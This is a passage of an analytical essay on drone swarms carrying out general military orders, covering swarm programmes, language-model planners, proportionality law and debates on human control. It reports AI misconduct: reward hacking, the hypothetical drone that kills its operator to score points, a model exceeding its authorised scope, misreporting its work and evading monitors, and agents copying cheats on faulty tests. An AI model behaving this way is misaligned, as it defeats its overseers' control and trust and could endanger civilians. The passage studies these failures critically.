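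The drones then carry out the plan, which for most of the night means hovering, watching and recharging. At three o'clock a van comes up the road from the south and drives round the barrier. Either the captain or the software must now decide whether the van is something the plan allows the drones to attack. This is the step at which the system selects an individual target. If the software sends the captain a picture and waits for approval, it has only proposed a target. If it doesn't ask, it must make every legal check that Sari describes, including deciding the van's legal status, before the van drives off.

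The system has to notice changes and replan throughout the operation. If a drone crashes, the software only has to reassign its task. If a shell destroys the barrier robot, the plan no longer works, and the software must find other tasks that serve the goal. It can ask the captain if the radio link is working. Otherwise it might carry on, keep watching but hold fire, or fly home, and someone must have decided beforehand which of these it may do. Replanning can also change who is at risk. If the system can no longer block the road and its only instruction is to keep the road closed, it may shoot sooner. The captain approved a plan that included the barrier, and may never have considered what should happen without it.

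The system's last job is to report what happened, what it attacked and what it has left. A good lieutenant would also report any doubts about a target.

### Planners that follow written rules

Engineers had most of these steps working, in some form, before language models were useful for them. In the mid-2010s DARPA started a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to let one person supervise a group of drones instead of several people flying each one. In the main demonstration, in the Arizona desert in 2019, real drones flew with as many as 14 simulated ones while testers switched on virtual threats and cut off communications and satellite navigation. By DARPA's account, the drones shared information, divided the objectives among themselves and kept to the mission's intent without live direction from people. This is decent evidence that drones can assign tasks,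 act and replan without a link, but not that they can recognise targets, because the targets were virtual too.

A second DARPA programme, *OFFSET* (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, 2017 to 2021), came closer to general orders. Its goal was to use swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots in towns, on missions that grew from isolating a building to raiding one to seizing several city blocks. In the final experiment, at an army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones for the contractor Raytheon BBN. That person chose from a library of ready-made tactics, such as surrounding a building, and the software worked out which vehicles would carry each one out. Printed markers like large barcodes represented hostile people, hazards and other things of interest. The robots only had to read these markers, so the exercise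 did not test whether they could recognise combatants.

Planners of this sort tend to produce the same plan from the same input, and an engineer can trace why a drone went where it did. But they can't do much with a goal that nobody foresaw. If the library has a tactic for blocking a road, the commander may select it, but the software can't infer that the farm track matters because of the engineers at the bridge. In *OFFSET*, the person in charge still interpreted the order and did most of the work of dividing it into tasks.

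### Language models as interpreters

The cautious way to use a language model is to use it only to interpret the order. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a small model turns a transcript of the spoken order into a structured list of constraints, and conventional algorithms then allocate the tasks and run the drones. The paper gives two reasons for this design. Large models that run in a distant data centre respond too slowly for someone supervising a swarm in real time, and language models sometimes make things up, which is dangerous when their output controls a physical machine.

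A search-and-rescue study shows how much work the interpreter saves. To send two drones to look at a building while a third relays their signals, an operator today has to find the coordinates, route each of the two around obstacles, set up their sensors, position the relay drone and watch all three. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) proposes having a language model work all of this out from the operator's speech and gestures. This help would presumably matter even more to a captain under fire than to a rescue worker.

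*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) also has the model write the plan. It turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that lists actions and what to do if one fails. A filter screens the command for safety before the model receives it, and a checker rejects any plan that contains an action missing from an approved list. Majeed and Majid compared eleven freely available models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, and concluded that such models can write useful swarm plans once developers have adapted them and added these checks.

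The approved list is a sensible safeguard, but it ensures only that the swarm can perform each step, not that the steps together do what the commander meant. If an armed swarm had "strike" on its list, a plan to strike every vehicle on the road and a plan to strike none could both pass.

In the most ambitious of these designs, the language model stays in charge throughout the mission. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) gave six leading models four swarm missions, stated as goals in plain language. Instead of writing code for each mission, the models used a fixed set of well-defined tools, which the study found essential for reliable long runs, especially with several drones. Guardrails that check the model's actions during the mission also helped. Models that produced more text were not reliably more successful. The researchers concluded that a separate layer of software should still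 sit between the model and the drones.

### Language models as planners

Military staffs are more interested in having language models propose whole plans, which they call courses of action. An early example is *COA-GPT*, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory published in 2024. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander enters the mission as text or images and gets options back within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The mission was to get friendly units over several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective, which is close to an order like "take the village". The language model achieved the mission better than other AI methods did, but it lost more of its own troops. Goecks and Waytowich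 designed the system for a person to review and amend the plan before anyone carried it out.

A year later, *WGSR-Bench* (June 2025) reported a less encouraging result. Its test agent used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to set objectives in a wargame and ordinary rules to turn those objectives into plans. The paper concluded that the strategic reasoning of language models was at an early stage. General-purpose models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what the best ones could do in a wargame today.

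Recent work focuses more on checking plans than on producing them. In *IFPV* (2026), language models draft an operational plan that must satisfy limits on space, resources and coordination between different vehicles. The system then simulates the plan and returns scores to improve the next draft. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) checks plans against an opponent. It uses 50 scenarios built from five templates, including an attack on air defences and a humanitarian evacuation. It keeps the friendly plan fixed and generates enemy replies, such as a single random reply or the best of eight.

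The value of such scores depends on the simulated war. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* rates plans with a checklist drawn from military doctrine (such as whether the objective is clear and supplies are adequate) and with a simplified wargame modelled on Lanchester's equations. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised these during the First World War to describe how two forces wear each other down. In the best-known version, each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. If 100 units fight 60 equally good ones to the finish, the larger side wins with √(100² − 60²) = 80 left. The study multiplies each side's strength by scores for quality and for agreement with doctrine before the fight begins. A plan that does well on the checklist is therefore bound to do better in the wargame, so the wargame score is not independent support for the checklist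 score. The researchers call both checks limited.

Lanchester's equations also have no term for civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers mostly judge military language models by tactical success, such as enemy casualties or ground gained, and seldom by whether the models stay within the law. A planner that closed the road but ignored the part of the order about the river could still get an excellent score if the test didn't measure compliance with that part.

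### What armed forces are building

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's order into tasks for many unmanned vehicles. The unit runs the contest with the US Navy and Lieutenant General Frank Donovan's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Donovan wanted people to command in plain language that states "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (DIU, 2026), which is very nearly the definition of a general order.

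The sample orders are more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to take up a slanting formation, which leaves the software almost nothing to decide. The other tells vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It resembles the road order, and the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "threat". The software has to keep working when the link is intermittent, and it must show operators accurately how good the link is, "preventing false assumptions of control". This seems a wise requirement, because a captain who wrongly believes that the drones will request approval before firing is worse off than one who knows that they can't.

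The Pentagon contest was planned in five phases over about six months, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases were to include finding targets and finally engaging them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered. OpenAI joined as a partner of two defence companies, but only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Several defence officials wanted to limit all generative AI to that role and keep it from controlling what the drones do, the same division of labour as in the cautious voice-command system.

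As of 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon had published no results. It said it would publish them when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Its announcement praised the programme's progress but named no winner and gave no figures. Outsiders can't yet tell whether any entrant's software has carried out a general order or has only moved boats into formation on request.

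In a related American test on 8 January 2026, called Swarm Forge, one leader drone and three explosive drones hit three mock tanks almost at once. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The order was therefore specific, like "destroy the tank at the north end of the bridge". The Pentagon's video can suggest more autonomy than the test demonstrated, because its narrator said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit".

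Still, this is an advance on what the US military had before. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, the Navy's earlier *SWARM* event used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and the drones in its *LOCUST* event flew choreographed ones. Replicator, which was meant to buy thousands of highly autonomous drones, missed its delivery goal.

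On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new headquarters for unmanned forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service is to set up its own component of the command. Creating the command requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command.

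The command's approved mission is mostly about supply, although its name suggests that machines will run the war. Its job is to build and sustain large, cheap unmanned forces while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than America does. This affects general orders indirectly, because once a force has more drones than people to fly them, somebody will want to give one order to fifty drones.

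Ukraine is already short of pilots, and it has gone furthest in using swarm software in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. The unit usually flew three drones together, one to observe and two to drop bombs, though the company had tested the software with up to 25. People set the target area and authorised the attack. The drones then planned their route and coordinated which would strike and when. This let three soldiers do work that otherwise took nine. Of the seven steps, the software handles assigning and acting, while the soldiers handle reading, splitting and approval. These missions are much stronger evidence than StarCraft battles, though the word "swarm" overstates the drones' independence.

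Public evidence about China consists mainly of numbers that Chinese institutions chose to release. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier supervising more than 200 drones, which reportedly divided the work among themselves and kept operating under jamming. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. They said it had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Neither report includes any measure of the quality of the decisions, which is more doubtful than the speed of such software.

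### A language model aboard the drone

The project that went furthest in handing decisions to a language model came from a small group of Russian freelancers. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that they used a coding tool from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic discovered this and blocked their accounts. The work, under the names "DronDoc" and "Serafim", began in mid-May 2026. The developers wanted a small language model on board, separate from Claude, to control when a drone would attack, observe or return to base.

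According to Anthropic, this onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. The developers had also used battlefield footage from Ukraine to train an image classifier that sorted targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian equipment on the friendly list. The Insider's account mentions no category for civilians. The developers' demonstrations repeatedly used one strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region, but the mission area included front-line cities and supply routes, where many people would be civilians.

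This reverses what the American officials wanted, which was for a language model to interpret the order but not control the drones' behaviour. The Russian design used the model to control behaviour during the attack, when a mistake is hardest to undo. This design is attractive because a model on board needs no radio link.

There are good reasons not to make too much of this case. The Insider describes a software simulator and rented computers, but no test flights. Anthropic judged the group to be freelancers who took civilian and military contracts, not an arm of the Russian state, and they used eight of their nine accounts for ordinary work unrelated to weapons. The developers said that Russia's defence ministry and a state research fund were paying them, but Anthropic could not verify this. The case was one of six involving conventional weapons that the company reported, according to The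 Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that nobody in these weapons cases used its most capable class of models. Even so, a few freelancers produced a design for the whole system, and a state with its own engineers could presumably get further.

### How far each kind of order has got

The technology for carrying out the four orders from the beginning is at very different stages, going by what governments, companies and researchers have made public. Secret programmes may well be further ahead.

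| The order | Where it stands | The best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the tank at the north end of the bridge" | Combat, routinely | Terminal guidance in Ukraine; Swarmer's small groups, whose target area people set |
| "Destroy any tank in this valley between four and six" | Combat, on incomplete evidence where a camera does the searching | The uncorroborated test near Bakhmut; the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia |
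| "Keep this road closed tonight" | Parts of it in trials, without live targets | *CODE*'s replanning without a link; *OFFSET*'s isolation of a building |
| "Take the village" | As an order to software, only in simulation | *COA-GPT* in StarCraft II; later planners in wargames |

*OFFSET* also practised seizing part of a town with real robots, but a human commander chose the tactics one by one. The Orchestrator challenge may already have produced better evidence for the road than the table shows, if its later phases went as planned.

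The gap between the second order and the third is wider than it looks in the table. Replanning, assigning tasks and flying without a link all work to some degree, and language models can turn a sentence into a plausible plan. But no published trial has combined these abilities and then let the software decide which vehicle counts as a threat on a real road with traffic.

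## How a machine can carry out a general order wrongly

Even if a group of drones could tell every soldier from every civilian and recognize every attempt to surrender, it could still carry out a general order badly, because it could know who is on a road without knowing what the commander wanted done there.

### Orders that fail even with perfect recognition

Some orders have more than one reasonable meaning. "Clear the school by noon" could mean driving out enemy fighters, removing mines, or evacuating the families sheltering inside. A lieutenant who attended the morning briefing knows which one is meant, but software that never received the briefing might identify everyone in the building correctly and still start the wrong job.

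Other orders leave out a limit that seemed too obvious to mention. Suppose a colonel orders drones to stop ammunition from crossing a river, and the planning software finds that the fastest way is to destroy the only bridge while nobody is on it. But the bridge carries a hospital's water main, and the colonel meant to cross it the next morning. A planner that searches for the fastest plan gives no weight to anything its instructions omit, so it will cut off the hospital's water to save a minute. Language models are less prone to this, but they still can't account for the next morning's crossing unless somebody gives them that information.

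A drone can also carry out an order wrongly because it is mistaken about something out of its view. Suppose a captain closes a road at dusk, knowing that families can still leave town by a farm track. At midnight a shell destroys a culvert and blocks the track. The drones at the barrier correctly recognise the next families as civilians, but turn them back into a town under bombardment because their map still shows the track as open.

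Software needs a way to measure success, so the order "keep this road closed" may become "no vehicle passes the barrier". Drones could get a perfect score by cratering the road, which would also stop ambulances, and enemy soldiers who left their trucks and walked round would not lower that score. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a real example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). A program learning to play Tetris found that it could avoid losing by pausing the game just before the last piece fell.

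Drones may also do what the commander wanted but go beyond the commander's authority. If a captain orders them to silence a mortar and its crew drives it across the border into a neutral country, the drones might follow and destroy it there. They would have hit the right target, but a captain has no authority to send weapons into a neutral country.

Finally, the purpose of an order can lapse. A ceasefire may begin while the drones have no radio link. Or an enemy officer may surrender by radio on behalf of a company, whose soldiers then wait in their trench with rifles beside them, making no gesture that a camera could pick up. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who in 2005 listed "They don't forget their orders" among the attractions of robots. After a ceasefire or surrender, that same trait could lead them to attack people who have stopped fighting.

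### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon carrying out its orders wrongly comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a conference in London in May 2023, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

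None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton soon said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*.

The story still illustrates a problem with incentives. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that kills the operator first can attack all ten and score 10. Obedience therefore scores higher only if the penalty for killing the operator is more than three points. Even then, a drone could destroy the tower instead and score 10 with no penalty. If the trainers penalise that too, they still have to anticipate attacks on the antenna and the power supply. It would be better to award a point for every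 refusal the drone obeys. Obedience would then also score 10, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting off the operator.

The story also makes sense only if the drone treats silence as permission to fire, or if it can change its own rules. If it needed a "yes" before firing, killing the operator would leave it unable to attack anything. The War Zone asked at the time whether the drone could change its own rules, and why the imagined designers had relied on points instead of making such attacks impossible. Armies do have a reason to treat silence as permission, since otherwise an enemy could stop every drone from firing by jamming the radio.

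The story is almost useless as evidence about real weapons. A program that learns by trial and error would normally have to kill its simulated operator by accident before it could learn that doing so raises its score, and somebody would have to build a simulation in which the operator can be killed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened the way Hamilton described. Scharre said that such surprises come more often from a system taking directions literally or finding a loophole in its scoring, and rarely from one understanding its situation and turning on its controller. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The arithmetic supports his point about the incentive, but it can't show how often a real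 system would act on it.

### What AI agents do with their instructions

Better evidence comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, which it did not always disclose accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions.

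Either of these faults would be serious in a drone, and both together would be worse. A captain whose radio link fails at midnight relies on the drones' own report the next morning to learn whether they crossed the river.

A more capable model can be better at staying within its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as an improvement on the previous model in this respect. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But a developer can improve this behaviour and then find it unsatisfactory again in the next update, so an army would have to retest its weapons each time.

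Agents can behave differently in groups than they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. Of the agents that ran on one OpenAI model and worked alone, 7% cheated by doing this. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

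A single added sentence could start the cheating. When Vaid told agents with no cheat in view that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheats in the networks after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

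Some results are more reassuring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

The same failure could occur with weapons because it doesn't depend on programming. An agent had a rule, a purpose and an imperfect check on its work, and it satisfied the check by breaking the rule. If one drone in a swarm fires on a car it should have let pass, and the swarm logs "road closed, mission accepted", that log could give other drones the same kind of example. Language models already translate orders for drones in the Pentagon's contest, and the Russian freelancers wanted one to control attacks.

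The cheating rates, however, probably don't carry over to drones at all. Vaid built a problem that no honest solution could pass, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Drones in swarms that divide up tasks with conventional algorithms don't read and imitate one another's work. Weapon developers can also restrict a drone to a short list of actions, while a coding agent can write nearly anything. And cheating ranged from never to almost always depending on the model and a sentence or two of instructions, so nobody could apply any one figure to a drone. The experiments are still good evidence that a swarm needs testing as a swarm, with the exact instructions it will receive in the field.

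### People misread orders too

People also carry out orders wrongly, pursue bad measures of success and fail to stop when they should. Lord Raglan's order at Balaclava sent British cavalry against the wrong guns. American commanders in Vietnam judged progress partly by counting enemy dead, and some units counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered. He took leaflets announcing the end of the war for enemy tricks, and gave up only when his former commander travelled there to cancel his orders.

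It would be unreasonable to demand that a machine never misread an order. Machines even have some advantages over human officers. Before a battle, an army can give its software the same order a thousand times, then change one word and see how its response changes, which would be impractical with a lieutenant. Once engineers find a mistake, they can correct it in every copy of the software.

Until someone finds the fault, every copy of the planning software may misread an order in the same way, just as identical detectors share their errors. Among a hundred lieutenants, a few would probably call headquarters to ask what a badly worded order means. It is very unusual for a soldier to fight on for decades after a war ends, as the Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda did, but a drone will carry on after any ceasefire if nobody has given it a way to receive the news. Researchers could test whether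 officers or planning software misread orders more often by giving both the same orders, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

Proportionality may be the hardest part of a general order to hand over to a machine. When an officer names a target, such as a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse, she can decide in advance how much harm to civilians would be acceptable. The drone then only has to estimate whether the attack would stay within her limit. But if she orders a swarm to take the village, the software chooses which buildings to attack, so it also has to judge how much harm to civilians would be acceptable in each attack.

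The philosopher Maciek Zając, in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023), divides this weighing into three steps: estimating the harm to civilians, estimating the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

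Software can already do much of the first step. American forces use a method that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Zając describes this as a matter of physics rather than ethics. He would also count indirect deaths, such as those of patients who can't call an ambulance because a strike on a bridge cut off the city's electricity. Because power stations rarely change location, he proposes loading their locations into the weapon, with restrictions on attacking near them.

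Military advantage is harder, and the critics' argument about it goes roughly like this:

1. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.
2. A machine that chooses its own targets must therefore estimate the advantage of each attack.
3. Military advantage has no unit of measurement, and it depends on the commander's plan and the state of the war.
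4. A machine can only calculate with quantities that somebody has defined for it.
5. Therefore such a machine cannot apply the rule.

The value of destroying a target depends on the state of the war and the commander's plans. Schmitt points out that destroying a command centre brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Zając says that a single tank may hardly matter unless it blocks the road a commander has chosen for a major offensive. The drone would then need information about the offensive, which a commander has good reasons not to store on a machine that may crash behind enemy lines.

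The fourth step is weaker than it once was, because a language model can now read a situation report and explain in ordinary words why one tank matters more than another, without anyone having defined a unit of advantage. But nobody has shown that its judgement is good. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military law and doctrine, includes a sample question about an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is a statement of the proportionality rule, so a model can get full marks without deciding whether 15 deaths are too many.

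Schmitt argued instead that the machine might not need to judge military advantage from scratch. He conceded that machines were unlikely to assess it robustly in the near future. But people could set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target and adjust it as the war changed. Software could then raise the limit by a set amount for a concentration of tanks, or lower it for a tank driving away from the front. He added that the law requires reasonable decisions, not perfect ones, from both people and machines.

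Zając proposes three ways of using such judgements: keeping autonomous weapons to areas without civilians, having commanders weigh particular strikes hours or days ahead, and giving each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", meaning the civilian harm acceptable in destroying it. He argues that price tags could capture ordinary soldiers' reasoning fairly well because that reasoning is simple. A tank commander rarely knows how destroying one enemy tank will affect the campaign. She destroys it because it might kill her, or because her side wins if it destroys more tanks than it loses.

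Limits on expected civilian deaths can still be misleading. Suppose the limit is one expected death for each tank destroyed. A strike with a 10% chance of killing ten people has the same expected harm as one that will certainly kill one person, although many commanders would regard them very differently. A swarm that destroys 40 tanks could also kill 40 civilians without exceeding the limit on any single attack, even if the enemy was already fleeing when the swarm reached the last ten tanks. Somebody has to lower the limits as the battle changes, which requires a working radio link. The software must also try to keep the harm below the limit, because the law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions even when the expected harm is not excessive.

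The bigger difficulty is that a list of preset values works for tanks but not for houses. The value of seizing a particular house in the village depends on the route of the assault, and under a general order the software chooses the route. Its plan would therefore determine how much military advantage each attack seems to bring, and a bad enough plan can make any house look vital. Zając notes that human commanders can't excuse an attack by overvaluing a useless position, since they are legally held to the standard of a reasonable commander. A post on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a system which exercises its own discretion over targets must meet that standard too. Somebody would therefore have to check that the plan for the village is reasonable before using it to justify any deaths.

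People are not very good at this weighing either. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople judge proportionality. The sample included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Experts disagree so widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable that their practical guidance is in serious doubt, according to a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*.

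The experts' disagreement weakens any claim that handing the judgement to a machine would replace a reliable method with an unreliable one. It also leaves engineers with no agreed answers for training or testing the machine. Unlike the experts, a fixed table of values would give the same answer every time, though that answer could be wrong in every village. Schmitt and Zając make a good case for preset limits in tank battles far from towns, but neither gives a way to leave the judgement to software where people live.

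### Limits, plans and rehearsals

The simplest remedy is to limit where and for how long the drones may attack. In a footnote, Schmitt quotes the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which required autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A boundary on the map would have kept the drones from chasing the mortar into the neutral country. That boundary should be kept in separate, simple software so that the planner can't change its own limits.

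Time limits can also make drones stop attacking after a ceasefire, even if no message reaches them. For example, their permission to attack might expire every two hours unless the commander renews it with a coded message. If a ceasefire starts at a random moment and the drones receive no message, they keep attacking for an hour on average and two at most. The renewal message needs a code because the enemy could otherwise send a false one, which is what Onoda thought the leaflets were. However, an enemy who can jam the radio for two hours can stop the whole swarm from attacking. A shorter interval protects more people after a ceasefire but makes jamming more effective.

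Neither kind of limit helps with an ambiguous order, but the machine can state its plan before acting, much as pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions back to them. If it replies "I will remove the fighters from the school by force", the officer who wanted the families evacuated can correct it in seconds. The machine should also state what it will do if the plan fails and what it expects to destroy. The colonel would probably notice a line about the bridge, but an officer may not notice something the plan leaves out.

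An officer will also read a long plan hastily, and even a clear plan is useful only if the machine follows it. GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work, which is a reason to doubt that a machine will do what it says. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. It makes more sense for the machine to turn its plan into a list of permitted targets, places and actions, which the officer approves and other software enforces. If a shell destroys the barrier and the new plan would use more force, the machine should have to ask for approval again. If it has no radio link, it could hold fire until somebody answers.

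Rehearsal in simulation is the best way to catch loopholes in scoring, since a program that pauses Tetris will usually do so in practice games too. Emelia Probasco, a former US Navy officer now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to Hamilton's story was that this is why the military tests in simulation. An army could simulate the road order thousands of times, with ceasefires, blocked tracks and dead radios. By the rule for error-free trials, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would show that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000, but only for the kinds of night the designers had included. There is a fair chance that they would also leave out a hazard that nobody thought to mention in the order, such as damage to the hospital's water main.

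## Human control when nobody approves each target

Map boundaries, expiring permissions and approved plans all limit what drones can do when nobody is watching them. Whether these limits also leave a commander in control depends on the definition of control, which governments and campaigners have disputed since at least 2013.

### Rival standards

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. The group wanted people to control each individual attack, and it listed three minimum requirements:

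- *Information*: the operator and planners know the target area, why something has been suggested as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- *Action*: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability*: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

An individual attack may include several target objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. British doctrine from 2011 described going from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some limits for a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

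Others soon used the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the omission leaves unclear whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify when a person must judge or how closely. American diplomats see that as an advantage. They argue that a gun defending against a heavy drone attack may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed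 "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

A good argument for preferring "judgement" to "control" is that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, as an American working paper observed in 2018. The word "appropriate" is a problem because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, so outsiders can hardly show that one of them fails the test. The wording could also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. However, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law containing the same phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

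The UN expert group started its final session with a draft that required "human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised two of these measures. The first allowed only a human to change the system's target and mission parameters, and the second required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

States then argued over word order. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel objected that people would tend to read "human judgment and control", as a single concept, to mean ongoing control over the weapon. The chair proposed "control and human judgment", under which people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Bangladesh feared that "indirectly" would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

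The new word order was still in the text on the last day. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the final report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but complains that states removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

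The ICRC took a middle position during the talks. It told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This is the most useful formulation for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, because it judges control by what the commander knows. But it gives no numerical limits, and the ICRC noted that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration.

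### Tracking and tracing

None of these standards explains what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain this using a theory from the philosophy of free will, which holds that people control an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of what produces the commander's action and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

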